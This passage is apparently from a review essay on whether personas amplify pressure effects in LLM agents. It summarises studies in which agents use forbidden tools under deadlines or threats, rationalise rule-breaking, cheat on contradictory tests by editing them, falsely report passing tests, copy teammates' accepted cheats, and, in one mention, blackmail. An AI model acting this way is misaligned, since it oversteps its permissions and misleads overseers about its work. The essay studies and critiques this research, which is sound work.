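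*Exploring the Dark side of conscientiousness* (Coleman, Furnham and Treglown, 2023) studied perfectionism together with a stressor, a poor relationship with one's boss. Among 716 people, those with worse relationships felt more strongly that they fell short of their own standards, though the correlation was only −.15. They were no more narcissistic and, if anything, slightly less so. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether a difficult boss makes people doubt their work or people who doubt their work get on less well with their boss.

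## Whether pressure enlarges a persona's effect in agents

The question is easier to test in agents than in managers. A researcher can give an agent the same task a hundred times with a deadline and a hundred times without one, with no memory carried over between attempts. Many researchers now measure the effect of pressure this way, but few also vary the persona.

### What pressure does without a special persona

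*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents tasks and two tools for finishing them, one safe and one forbidden. In one task, the forbidden tool gave the agent access rights it wasn't supposed to have. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error and a message that the agent hadn't caused it. The tasks covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes agents copying themselves or gathering resources.

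An agent that kept trying the safe tool, or gave up, received up to twelve increasingly severe messages. The early ones came from automated systems and the last ones from executives or board members. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure: lack of time, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's operation, offers of more power, or signs that nobody was checking its work. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour away.

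The table shows how often agents used the forbidden tool. For the last column, the researchers gave that tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings about it.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
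| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

All six kinds of pressure raised the rates. When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the agents said no in over 99% of cases, so they understood the rule.

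Part of the rise may come from repetition. The score counts any use of the forbidden tool up to the last message, so an agent under pressure had 13 rounds to fail, and an agent without pressure had one. With a constant 4.7% chance of failing in each round, GPT-4o would fail in 46% of runs even if the messages had no effect. Its actual score was 46.1%. Repetition alone would probably produce a smaller rise, since an agent that resists once in a scenario is likely to resist again. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, only half its actual rate.

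Sehwag and colleagues also report that GPT-4o made over 90% of its forbidden calls immediately after a pressure message, which they interpret as a sudden collapse under pressure. But GPT-4o often gave up on the task within a round and could then act again only when the next message arrived. A control group that received twelve neutral reminders would have separated the effect of pressure from the effect of being asked again.

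Repetition can't explain the differences between models, because every model went through the same procedure. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 failed almost equally often, but under pressure one failed in 78% of scenarios and the other in 12%. If these were two personas on one model, the result would fit the pattern that derailer researchers describe, where a weakness is invisible until conditions get worse. A test without pressure can therefore miss large differences between agents, though here the difference was the model.

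### Broken rules and better excuses

Jiang and Tang divide the sources of pressure into three groups. The first is scarce resources, such as too little time or money to follow the rules. The second is an environment that obstructs the agent, for example with tools that keep failing or rules that don't fit the situation. The third is social pressure, such as a user who pleads, gets angry or emphasizes how much depends on the result.

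The researchers built 1,000 tasks by adapting three existing benchmarks, which cover travel planning, online tools and websites, and adding 50 medical cases. They added strict rules that conflicted with the user's goal and compared low-pressure and high-pressure versions of the tasks. At each step, a program measured the share of applicable rules the agent followed. An agent counted as successful if it reached the goal, even by breaking a rule, or if it refused with a good explanation when no valid plan existed.

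| Model | Rules kept, low → high pressure | Success, low → high pressure | Excuse score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% → 32.2% | 13.1% → 9.2% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% → 32.8% | 12.2% → 11.6% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% → 39.7% | 48.1% → 50.0% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% → 46.8% | 66.3% → 58.5% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% → 54.5% | 60.9% → 69.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-4o followed fewer rules under pressure but succeeded more often, which suggests that it broke rules to finish its tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro also followed fewer rules but succeeded less often, so breaking rules didn't always help.

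The excuse score measures how far an agent's written reasoning justifies a violation. A firm refusal scores 0, forgetting the rule scores 2, and arguing that the goal is important enough to override the rule scores 5. GPT-4o assigned the scores, including those for its own reasoning, but it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.3% of 300 sampled cases. The more capable models wrote more elaborate excuses. In a typical case, the agent searched for trains, found none that would arrive on time, and then described booking a forbidden flight as a necessary exception.

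Jiang and Tang conclude that advanced reasoning speeds up the decline in safety, but their data show more clearly that it improves models' excuses for breaking rules. Under pressure, rule-keeping fell from its initial level by 23% for GPT-4o and 24% for the much weaker Qwen3-8B. It fell by only 8% for Llama 3 70B, whose excuse score was in the middle. Even under pressure, GPT-4o kept a larger share of the rules than the Qwen and Llama models did without pressure. Similarly, Sehwag and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its use of forbidden tools (a correlation of about .10).

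Pressure doesn't always lead to rule-breaking. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions in which a rule conflicts with a goal, compares models with people. People followed the rule in 71.8% of cases without pressure and in 42% to 52% with it. GPT-5 referred the decision to somebody else in 31.3% of cases without pressure and in 54% to 72% with it. The prospect of personal gain made people break rules more often but models less often. An agent also fails if it refers decisions to its manager that it was supposed to handle itself, so an experiment that counts only broken rules may miss part of pressure's effect.

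### Reminders of the rules

Some experiments vary both the pressure and the wording of the system prompt, though the added text is a direct instruction rather than a persona. They show whether a few lines of prompt can have a larger effect under pressure than without it.

Jiang and Tang tried stating the rules more prominently and repeating them. This raised Qwen3-32B's rule-keeping from 45.8% to 52.3% under low pressure and from 32.8% to 40.9% under high pressure, which are similar gains of 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. The same change lowered GPT-4o's rule-keeping by about 3 points in both conditions.

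In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found much larger differences. Their agent, a purchasing assistant called Penny, had to recommend one of five suppliers of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation favoured the two certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. In some runs, an employee applied one of nine kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, an appeal to cost or a claim that a manager had approved an exception. In some, the system prompt also told the agent to follow all laws "regardless of user request".

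A deadline was the most effective pressure. The table shows how often six of the twelve models chose a certified supplier when the fine for breaking the rule was small. The figures without pressure come from a baseline experiment with the same rule and fine.

| Model | No pressure | Deadline | Deadline plus instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | at least 84% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | at least 84% | 9% | 45% |
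| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 0% | 16% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from at most 25 answers, but the result for Qwen is too large to be noise. Without pressure, Qwen already complied at least 84% of the time, so the instruction could have raised its compliance by at most 16 percentage points. Under a deadline, it raised compliance by 100 points. A line in a system prompt can therefore have a far larger effect under pressure than without it, at least in one model. In DeepSeek, the line had no effect under a deadline.

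Okamoto and colleagues call deadlines a universal vulnerability, but their set-up made deadlines unusually powerful. The certified suppliers needed seven or eight days to deliver and the others only two or three, so a tight deadline made the lawful choice useless to the employee. A claim that a manager had approved an exception didn't change which suppliers could deliver in time. The rule was also worded weakly in these runs, stating that a regulation covered such purchases without ordering the agent to comply. When the rule was an explicit requirement and the prompt mentioned no fine, most models complied every time.

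### Why separate studies can't reveal an interaction

These results can't be combined with the persona studies to predict how an agent with a persona will behave under pressure. The experiments vary either the persona without pressure or the pressure on a default model with no persona. None includes a run with both, so the data are compatible with an interaction of any size, and more experiments of the same two types wouldn't narrow the range. Even if a persona and a deadline each make an agent somewhat more careless, their combined effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

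Even when the same researchers study personas and pressure in the same models, they may not test the two together. *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (2024) describes adding Big Five descriptions to a basic test prompt and, separately, adding a statement that the model was under low or high stress. Because the two were added separately, the results can't show whether stress harms performance more under, say, a neurotic persona. The stress statement also described how the model felt without changing the task, so it was closer to a persona than to a stressor.

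The benchmark by Sehwag and colleagues tests agents under pressure in 161 assigned roles, but each role has its own tasks and tools. If a laboratory manager failed more often than a network engineer, either the role or the task could be responsible. Giving several roles the same tasks would solve this, and it wouldn't require a new benchmark because existing ones already contain matched versions of each task. *Lumen-bench* (2026), for example, presents each scenario once without pressure and in five versions that each add one sentence, such as a warning that the deadline is in an hour. Running all six versions with and without a persona would provide the data needed to test whether pressure enlarges the persona's effect.

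### An identity that follows the agent to a new model

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) varied both an assigned identity and pressure. They mainly wanted to know whether an agent behaves the same after a company replaces the model behind it. They tested GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with and without the same stored identity. Part of it described a "compliance-aware enterprise assistant" with principles such as "Pressure is a signal, not a command." The rest was invented memories in which the agent had refused a manager's request to skip a check, followed a rule that a colleague claimed everyone ignored, and finished its paperwork despite time pressure.

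This is much more than a persona line. The principles name the behaviour the experiment measures, and the memories serve as examples of it. The experiment had no condition with only the description or only the memories, so it can't show which part had an effect. It also had no control with neutral text of the same length.

The agents faced multiple-choice decisions in twelve regulated fields. Some decisions came with no special pressure, some with urgency, some with a manager's demand, and some with an argument that the rule wasn't legitimate. After the agent chose, a follow-up message challenged its choice. Another model then judged whether the final choice complied with the rules. There were 5,760 runs, including repeats and runs with a modified identity.

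The effect of the identity is the agent's compliance rate with the identity minus its rate without it. A positive number means the identity helped the agent keep the rules. The table gives this difference in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Pressure | Gemma | GLM | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.1 (0.8 to 8.3) | −1.7 (−6.2 to 1.8) | +3.3 (−4.2 to 12.4) |
| Urgency | +6.7 (1.7 to 13.3) | −1.6 (−9.1 to 4.2) | +5.1 (−0.8 to 13.5) |
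| Manager's demand | +2.5 (−0.8 to 5.8) | −0.1 (−6.0 to 5.3) | −1.7 (−8.3 to 4.2) |
| Attack on the rule | +10.0 (3.3 to 18.3) | +2.5 (−0.2 to 6.8) | −1.8 (−6.9 to 2.5) |

The identity helped Gemma most when somebody attacked the rule's legitimacy. It had no significant effect on GLM or DeepSeek under any kind of pressure. Kang and colleagues suggest that if a model is receptive to memories of resisting pressure, they protect the agent against attacks on a rule's legitimacy. However, the memories also included a refusal to a manager, and the identity helped Gemma least when a manager made the demand.

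The figures for Gemma look like an interaction, but they don't establish one. A significant effect in one row and a smaller effect in another can still differ by chance. The interaction for attacks on the rule is the difference between the two effects:

10.0 − 4.1 = 5.9 percentage points

Kang and colleagues don't test this difference. Judging by the widths of their intervals, its standard error is about 4 points, so the true value could be zero or slightly negative. The interaction is 2.6 points for urgency and −1.6 for a manager's demand. DeepSeek's interaction for attacks on the rule is −5.1, opposite in sign to Gemma's, and could also easily be due to chance.

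The study's design makes these estimates less reliable. Each cell of the table compares 120 runs with the identity to 120 without it, but each set of 120 is only 24 decisions run five times. Gemma's 10-point gain amounts to about twelve runs, which could come from as few as three decisions. The condition without pressure still included the message challenging the agent's choice, so it wasn't entirely free of pressure. Compliance was also close to its maximum, with Gemma complying in 97.1% of all runs with the identity and 91.2% without it. If an identity raises compliance to nearly 100% everywhere, it will appear to help most where compliance was lowest. The paper gives only differences for each kind of pressure, not the underlying rates, so readers can't check whether the pattern would remain on the odds scale.

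The evidence that models respond differently to the identity is stronger. Across all conditions, the identity raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and lowered GLM's by 0.2, a gap about three times its standard error. The two models complied about equally often without it, so the gap isn't explained by Gemma having more room to improve. This supports the view that persona effects differ between models. The difference couldn't be predicted from what the agents said beforehand. When asked how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, all three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, with or without the identity.

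Derailer researchers would also want to know whether a useful trait does harm under pressure. This experiment couldn't detect such harm because the identity it assigned described the same resistance that the test rewarded. Even an agent rigid enough to follow every rule to the letter would have scored 100%.

### Two other combinations

Two experiments on roles also combined a persona with something like a stressor, although neither set out to measure an interaction. In Harada's emergency cases, only the clinician who was both busy and efficient skipped the necessary safety check. Taken at face value, this is the largest possible interaction, because neither factor alone led to a skipped check.

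This result also fits the derailer account best, since efficiency, normally a virtue, became dangerous only when time was short. But it rests on only four cases, and the time pressure came from the description of the clinician, not from a deadline on the task. Describing the clinician as busy and efficient may have the effect of a single instruction to hurry.

The "seasoned professional" persona that Zhang, You and colleagues tested made the model better at noticing unclear requests, but also made it ask unnecessary questions about clear ones. If ambiguity is the stressor, the persona helped under stress and did harm in its absence, which is the opposite of what a derailer should do. This is probably because a habit of asking questions is useful only when information is missing.

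### Which stressors researchers have tested with personas

| Stressor | Persona and stressor varied together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline or urgency | Kang and colleagues; Harada, in the persona text | No clear interaction; a very large one in four cases |
| Manager's demand or attack on a rule | Kang and colleagues | No clear interaction |
| Ambiguity | Zhang, You and colleagues | Helps with unclear requests, harms with clear ones |
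| Repeated failure or broken tools | Apparently none | |
| Scarce money or computing resources | Apparently none | |
| Threats to the agent's own operation | Apparently none | |

The table leaves out the experiments on agreeable personas and sycophancy because they had no calm condition for comparison. A user who insists on an opinion does create a conflict, but a model can't give in unless a user is pressing an opinion. The experiments therefore measured how personas differ under one kind of pressure, not whether the pressure enlarged the difference. To find out, a researcher could measure how often each persona answers correctly when the user has no opinion, and again when the user insists on a wrong one.

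The personas in the crossed experiments also described the relevant conduct quite directly, by mentioning compliance, efficiency or asking questions. No published experiment seems to have tested an ordinary trait persona, such as "thorough" or "bold", on the same tasks with and without a deadline. That would be the most direct test of whether agents have derailers.

### Internal states that come before cheating

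In people, stress may lead to derailment by causing a state such as exhaustion or anxiety. Researchers have started to look for comparable states inside language models. If pressure affects models through such a state, a persona might change how strong that state becomes.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who each experience one of 171 emotions. From the model's internal activity during these stories, they derived a pattern for each emotion, such as "calm" or "desperate". The patterns reflect the text and also influence how often the model cheats on tasks, resorts to blackmail or flatters a user. The researchers call these "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything.

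*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes the comparison with biology, arguing that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas these patterns only alter the model's output. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The patterns mostly reflect the passage the model is processing, although the model can look back at earlier passages. An agent therefore doesn't tire as a manager does, but a record of its failures can stay in the text it reads at every step.

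Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a state tied to such failures. They had three models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks that went well or badly, none of which involved cheating, and calculated:

task badness = average activity in "going badly" stories − average activity in "going well" stories

The result is a direction in the model's internal activity, and researchers can measure how far the activity points that way at any moment. They checked this measure by showing the models messages saying that a program had failed its tests for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds. The measure rose with the number of failures, up to about ten, but not with the number of seconds.

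They then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by editing them. In the ten turns before the model cheated, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall strength of its activity. In runs without cheating, task badness rose by only 0.2 points over the comparable period. After the model cheated, task badness fell to 0.8%. No particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs cheated.

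Changing Qwen's level of task badness also changed how often it cheated. On one task, it normally cheated in 97% of runs, but in only 39% when the researchers subtracted a moderate amount of task badness from its activity. On another task, adding the same amount raised cheating from 41% to 87%. With less task badness, the model still recognised that the tests were contradictory, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. When the researchers subtracted twice as much, it stopped cheating but often reported that failing tests had passed. Even the moderate amount was about ten times the rise that naturally occurs before a typical cheat, so the natural rise probably has a much smaller effect.

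The pattern also differed between models. Gemma 4 31B showed a similar rise on the contradictory tests, but not on a set of business tasks where it could copy a competitor's work. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did not vary personas, but their method could show how a persona might interact with pressure. Suppose one agent described as patient and another described as impatient both fail the same test ten times. If the patient agent shows less task badness and cheats less, the persona has probably weakened that state. If both agents show the same task badness and the patient one still cheats less, the persona is changing how the agent acts in that state.

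## How personas behave when agents disagree

In the experiments on pressure, the conflict mostly came from a user, a manager or a rule. Agents in a team can also conflict with each other, for example when they propose incompatible plans or bargain over a price. Such a dispute can be a stressor too, as role conflict seems to be for employees. A persona might change what the team decides, or only how heated the dispute sounds.

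### Debates where the tone changed and the answers didn't

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models debate 50 political and social questions. At each turn, Qian instructed the speaker to be friendly and seek common ground, to be neutral, or to be hostile and stress-test the other position. Depending on the committee, models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71–96% of friendly replies and 10–19% of hostile ones. Yet a model's answer at its last turn matched its initial answer in 92–97% of comparisons.

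These were instructions about tone, which are narrower than a persona. Qian also set the tone turn by turn, so the final figure doesn't compare hostile debates with friendly ones. Because the questions had no correct answer, an agent that kept its position hadn't failed.

Borchers and colleagues had agents label tutoring transcripts, a task that did have correct answers. Mixed personas slowed agreement, but they didn't make deadlock more likely or change how often the final label was right. Teams weren't generally better than single agents either. Of 432 comparisons, 70 showed a significant difference, and the single agent did better in 65 of those. But the task produced little conflict. The agents had a detailed codebook, and with every model they most often agreed immediately.

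### Teams of disagreeable agents

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* gave every agent in a team the same personality and compared three kinds of work. Teams of three wrote software, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs bargained over consumer products. The prompt for low agreeableness began "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". Those words may provoke hostility rather than just disagreement, so the researchers also tried a blunt but inoffensive version, "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus".

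Each cell in the table gives the result without a persona, with the hostile wording, and with the blunt wording. Milestones are steps towards a finished project, as judged by a language model.

| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Bargaining runs that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 / 9.5 / 10.6 | 10.5 / 3.5 / 8.9 | 37% / 1% / 16% |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 / 10.9 / 11.9 | 17.0 / 11.8 / 12.4 | No deals in any condition |
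| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 / 8.8 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 5.8 / 6.1 | 18% / 0% / 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 / 12.4 / 10.0 | 10.5 / 10.8 / 12.8 | 31% / 0% / 10% |

The hostile wording changed how the agents talked. In GPT-4o's coding teams, disagreements rose from 0% to 45% of what the agents expressed, and acknowledgements of a colleague's contribution fell from 56% to 7%. One Claude agent called its colleague "you incompetent fool", but Claude's coding teams reached as many milestones as before.

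The researchers conclude that coding protects a team from the effects of its arguments, because a program has to follow the rules of the programming language however rudely the agents discuss it, while a research idea has no such constraint. This explanation fits GPT-4o, which lost 14% of its milestones in coding and 66% in research. It fits the other models less well, since Grok-3 lost 23% in coding and 30% in research, and Claude lost none in either. The coding estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o runs from a small improvement to a loss of about one and a half standard deviations.

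The effect was largest in bargaining, partly because "uncooperative" is close to an instruction not to settle. To check whether the agents were simply refusing, the researchers told another group never to accept an offer. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents almost never closed a deal, but they still haggled, moving away from their opening price in 90% of runs, compared with 63% in the other group.

The blunt wording is more useful to a developer, who might well describe an agent as candid and independent-minded. It reduced the number of deals by more than half in all three models that made any. The phrase "skeptical of consensus" may account for some of this drop, since it is effectively an instruction to distrust agreement.

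High agreeableness had little effect on coding or research, but it raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal to 71% in GPT-4o and 60% in Claude. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean the agents negotiated better, because an agent can always get a deal by conceding.

A smaller pilot put one disagreeable agent in an otherwise ordinary team. GPT-4o's research teams reached 9.7 milestones when that agent spoke first, but only 4.2 when it spoke second. Grok-3's coding teams reached 7.1 milestones when the disagreeable agent spoke second, fewer than the 10.9 they reached when every agent was disagreeable. DeepSeek's research teams didn't follow this pattern, so a developer couldn't rely on having the disagreeable agent speak first.

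### What agreeable agents concede

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people in the same dispute. A buyer and a seller negotiate over a refund, negative reviews and an apology after a quarrel about a sports jersey bought online for a sick nephew. The researchers took 248 dialogues between people with known personalities, then had pairs of models play the same roles with personality profiles drawn from the same distribution.

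None of the Big Five traits predicted how well people did, but more agreeable agents scored significantly worse when run on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scoring may explain part of this. Kwon and colleagues made agreeable agents care more about the apology, and the score weights each issue by how much the agent cares about it, so agreeableness changed the measure as well as the behaviour.

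Neurotic human participants were less likely to accept an offer, and no model reproduced this. In Han and colleagues' similar refund task, though, highly neurotic agents conceded less than 10% for most of the dialogue, about as little as disagreeable ones. A neurotic persona can therefore make an agent stubborn, but perhaps not in every model or set-up.

### A chair who decides for the team

Negotiators need each other's consent, but in many teams one agent hears the arguments and then decides, so its persona can affect the outcome more directly. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a surgical department of seven agents that discussed 20 published cases of a disease in which worn bones and discs in the neck compress the spinal cord. The agents' reports on each patient were identical in every run, and one agent always argued for treatment without surgery. Only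 the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed.

An autocratic chair ruled for immediate surgery in 93% of runs and an avoidant one in 2%. A consultative chair did so in 52%, close to the 57% for a chair without a persona. Almost every chair still planned surgery eventually, so the personas mainly changed whether the chair chose to operate at once or order more tests first.

The autocratic and avoidant personas also made the department look more reliable. Without a persona, three runs of the same case all agreed in 50% of cases. With an autocratic chair they agreed in 85%, and with an avoidant one in 90%. But a chair that nearly always gives the same ruling will agree with itself whatever the patient's condition. The autocratic chair chose immediate surgery in 56 of 60 runs and tests in the other four, so three runs picked at random would all agree with probability

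(56/60)³ + (4/60)³ ≈ 0.81

The observed 85% agreement is barely higher than chance. For the chair without a persona, chance agreement is only 25%, so its 50% agreement better reflects differences between the patients. In the researchers' terms, the personas reduced noise (scatter among judgements that should agree) by adding bias (a shift of all judgements in one direction).

In one case, a 75-year-old man had a compressed spinal cord, but his difficulty walking might also have come from excess fluid in the brain. Without a persona, the chair reached three different conclusions in three runs. With the autocratic persona, it chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. The real patient had that surgery, got worse over the following year, and then needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

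Bai and colleagues wrote two versions of each persona, one as rules of conduct and one as traits alone. The trait version of the avoidant chair described anxiety and a fear of blame but did not mention tests, treatment or the family. The table shows which behaviours still appeared without the rules.

| Chair | Behaviour | No persona | Rules | Traits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | Operates at once | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
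| Autocratic | Leaves warning signs unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic | Includes a backup plan | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant | Orders tests before deciding | 42% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Avoidant | Number of tests | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Avoidant | Passes the decision to the family | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

Traits alone changed how soon the chair committed itself and how much it checked. This is good evidence that a persona can give an agent a weakness that the persona's text doesn't name. The researchers had derived the expected behaviours from psychological theory, and they fixed their hypotheses after a first round of runs but before the repeats.

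Traits alone didn't make the chair ignore warnings, drop the backup plan or hand the decision to the family, even though the autocratic chair was described as tending to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training suppresses conduct that breaks medical norms. The rules worked partly as behavioural anchors, because they called for short plans and for involving the family. They didn't call for ignoring warning signs, but a short plan has less room to mention them.

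The effects kept the same direction when the researchers reworded the rules and when they switched the chair and deputy from a DeepSeek model to GPT-5.6 Terra. This is some evidence that persona effects aren't specific to one model, though the check covered only ten cases with one run each. The deputy's prompt also changed along with the chair's, so the effects can't be attributed to the chair's prompt alone.

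### Roles against payoffs

The surgical agents disagreed about what was best for one patient. In other teams, members have different interests, and an agent's role can conflict with its incentives. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or produce cleanly. The researchers varied whether the agents had a persona describing their role's motives and whether they could see a table of everyone's payoffs.

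In 41 scenarios, the environmentally friendly outcome was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. In the other 12, the equilibrium was a "tragedy" in which the factory pollutes, the government doesn't regulate, the activist doesn't campaign and the citizen buys cheap goods.

With personas, all four models reached the tragedy equilibrium very rarely or never, even when they could see the payoffs. Without personas and with visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 90% of the tragedy runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B never reached one in any condition. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas override incentives, and that only the Qwen models respond to payoffs without them.

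The measure may overstate the personas' influence because it requires all four agents to choose the equilibrium action. An activist who campaigns regardless of payoff is enough to reduce the rate to zero, even if the industrialist pollutes every time.

An agent that follows payoffs should also reach the equilibrium when it is the friendly outcome. A larger problem for the conclusion about payoffs is that Qwen2.5-32B, without personas, did so 96% of the time with hidden payoffs but only 17% with visible ones. It may have been shifting towards selfish choices in general, regardless of payoff. The prompt without a persona also told agents to act strategically, which could have encouraged selfish choices. So the experiment shows that role descriptions can keep agents acting in character when incentives favor other choices, but not that agents without them respond rationally to incentives.

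### Risk personas written as intentions

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* used personas that state an attitude and an intention instead of a role, such as "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the bolder option." None of the personas mentioned the task. In each round, an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B chose one of nine locations. Location L was worth L² points, from 1 to 81, but higher-numbered locations were closer to a predator whose attack lost the agent 10 points. Agents had to learn the chance of an attack from experience.

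The researchers wrote eight versions and tested each on 50 agents, 400 in all. From the choices, they estimated a parameter θ in

value of a location = P(safe) × reward^θ − P(attack) × 10^θ

At θ = 1, an agent counts points at their full value. Below 1, large rewards count for less, and at θ = 0 only safety matters. People had an average θ of 0.74.

The bold and neutral wordings worked roughly as written, with θ at 1.40 and 0.70 for the versions the researchers kept. The cautious wordings had too strong an effect. Agents that read "you lean toward the safer option" avoided risk entirely, choosing location 1 in every round, where they could earn at most one point. This resembles an overused strength, and a developer who tested only whether the agent was cautious would have missed the problem.

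The researchers dropped both openly cautious versions. The persona they used as "averse" preferred "the highest average payoff" and weighed gains and losses evenly. Taken literally, that describes an agent with a θ of 1, but these agents behaved as if θ were 0.33. The personas' wording predicted their broad order but not the strength of each one.

The agents then worked in 400 pairs, whose members chose separately and foraged at the midpoint of their two choices. In both these pairs and 382 pairs of people, each member moved towards the other's preference. The bolder member moved further among people (0.54 locations against 0.34), while the more cautious one moved further among agents (0.67 against 0.36). When a bold agent worked with a risk-averse one, their average choice rose from 5.2 alone to 5.7 together. A developer who pairs the two to balance each other may therefore get a team that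 leans towards risk. That was an advantage in this game because the losses from attacks were small compared with the rewards.

People also tended to move closer when their partner had just done so, and they adjusted more the further apart they were. Agents adjusted to the distance only about a fifth as much and showed no detectable response to their partner's last move. Their results looked like compromises but involved little give and take. The study used only one model, and the fixed persona statement at the start of every call may itself have made the agents less responsive.

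### Colleagues who cheat

An agent also reads its teammates' work, and this can change its behavior even without a persona. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what each agent could see of its teammates' submissions.

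GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a colleague's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This difference is far larger than the one the stored identity produced in Kang and colleagues' experiment. Models also differed here, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

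Permission and know-how both seem to make agents more likely to cheat. When a sentence told agents that the system accepts code that passes the tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Neither group had seen a cheat. Showing agents an anonymous snippet of working cheat code raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated.

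In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may be due to differences between problems, since all the agents in a network worked on the same problem and some problems are easier to cheat on. The experiments with planted records don't have this weakness.

Vaid assigned no personas, so nobody knows whether a "by the book" agent would resist a colleague's example or a "team player" would follow it sooner. A persona that makes an agent speak up might help its colleagues if the agent spoke early enough. After an honest agent warned its colleagues in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the system had already accepted it.

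## Which parts of derailer research carry over to agents

Derailer researchers assume that a manager has stable traits, that these traits are useful in moderation, and that the manager keeps them in check by self-monitoring, which weakens under load. They also assume that colleagues can see the resulting behaviour, and that researchers can use a questionnaire to compare the manager with other people. Perhaps only some of these assumptions hold for agents.

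### Stable traits

A persona prompt gives a model much the same character at the start of each conversation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with strong, moderate or few signs of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and describe a typical workday. Three language models that couldn't see the persona then rated each description on a clinical scale from 0 to 36. The choice of persona explained 89.5% of the variance in these ratings, a figure that is high partly because the personas were so different.

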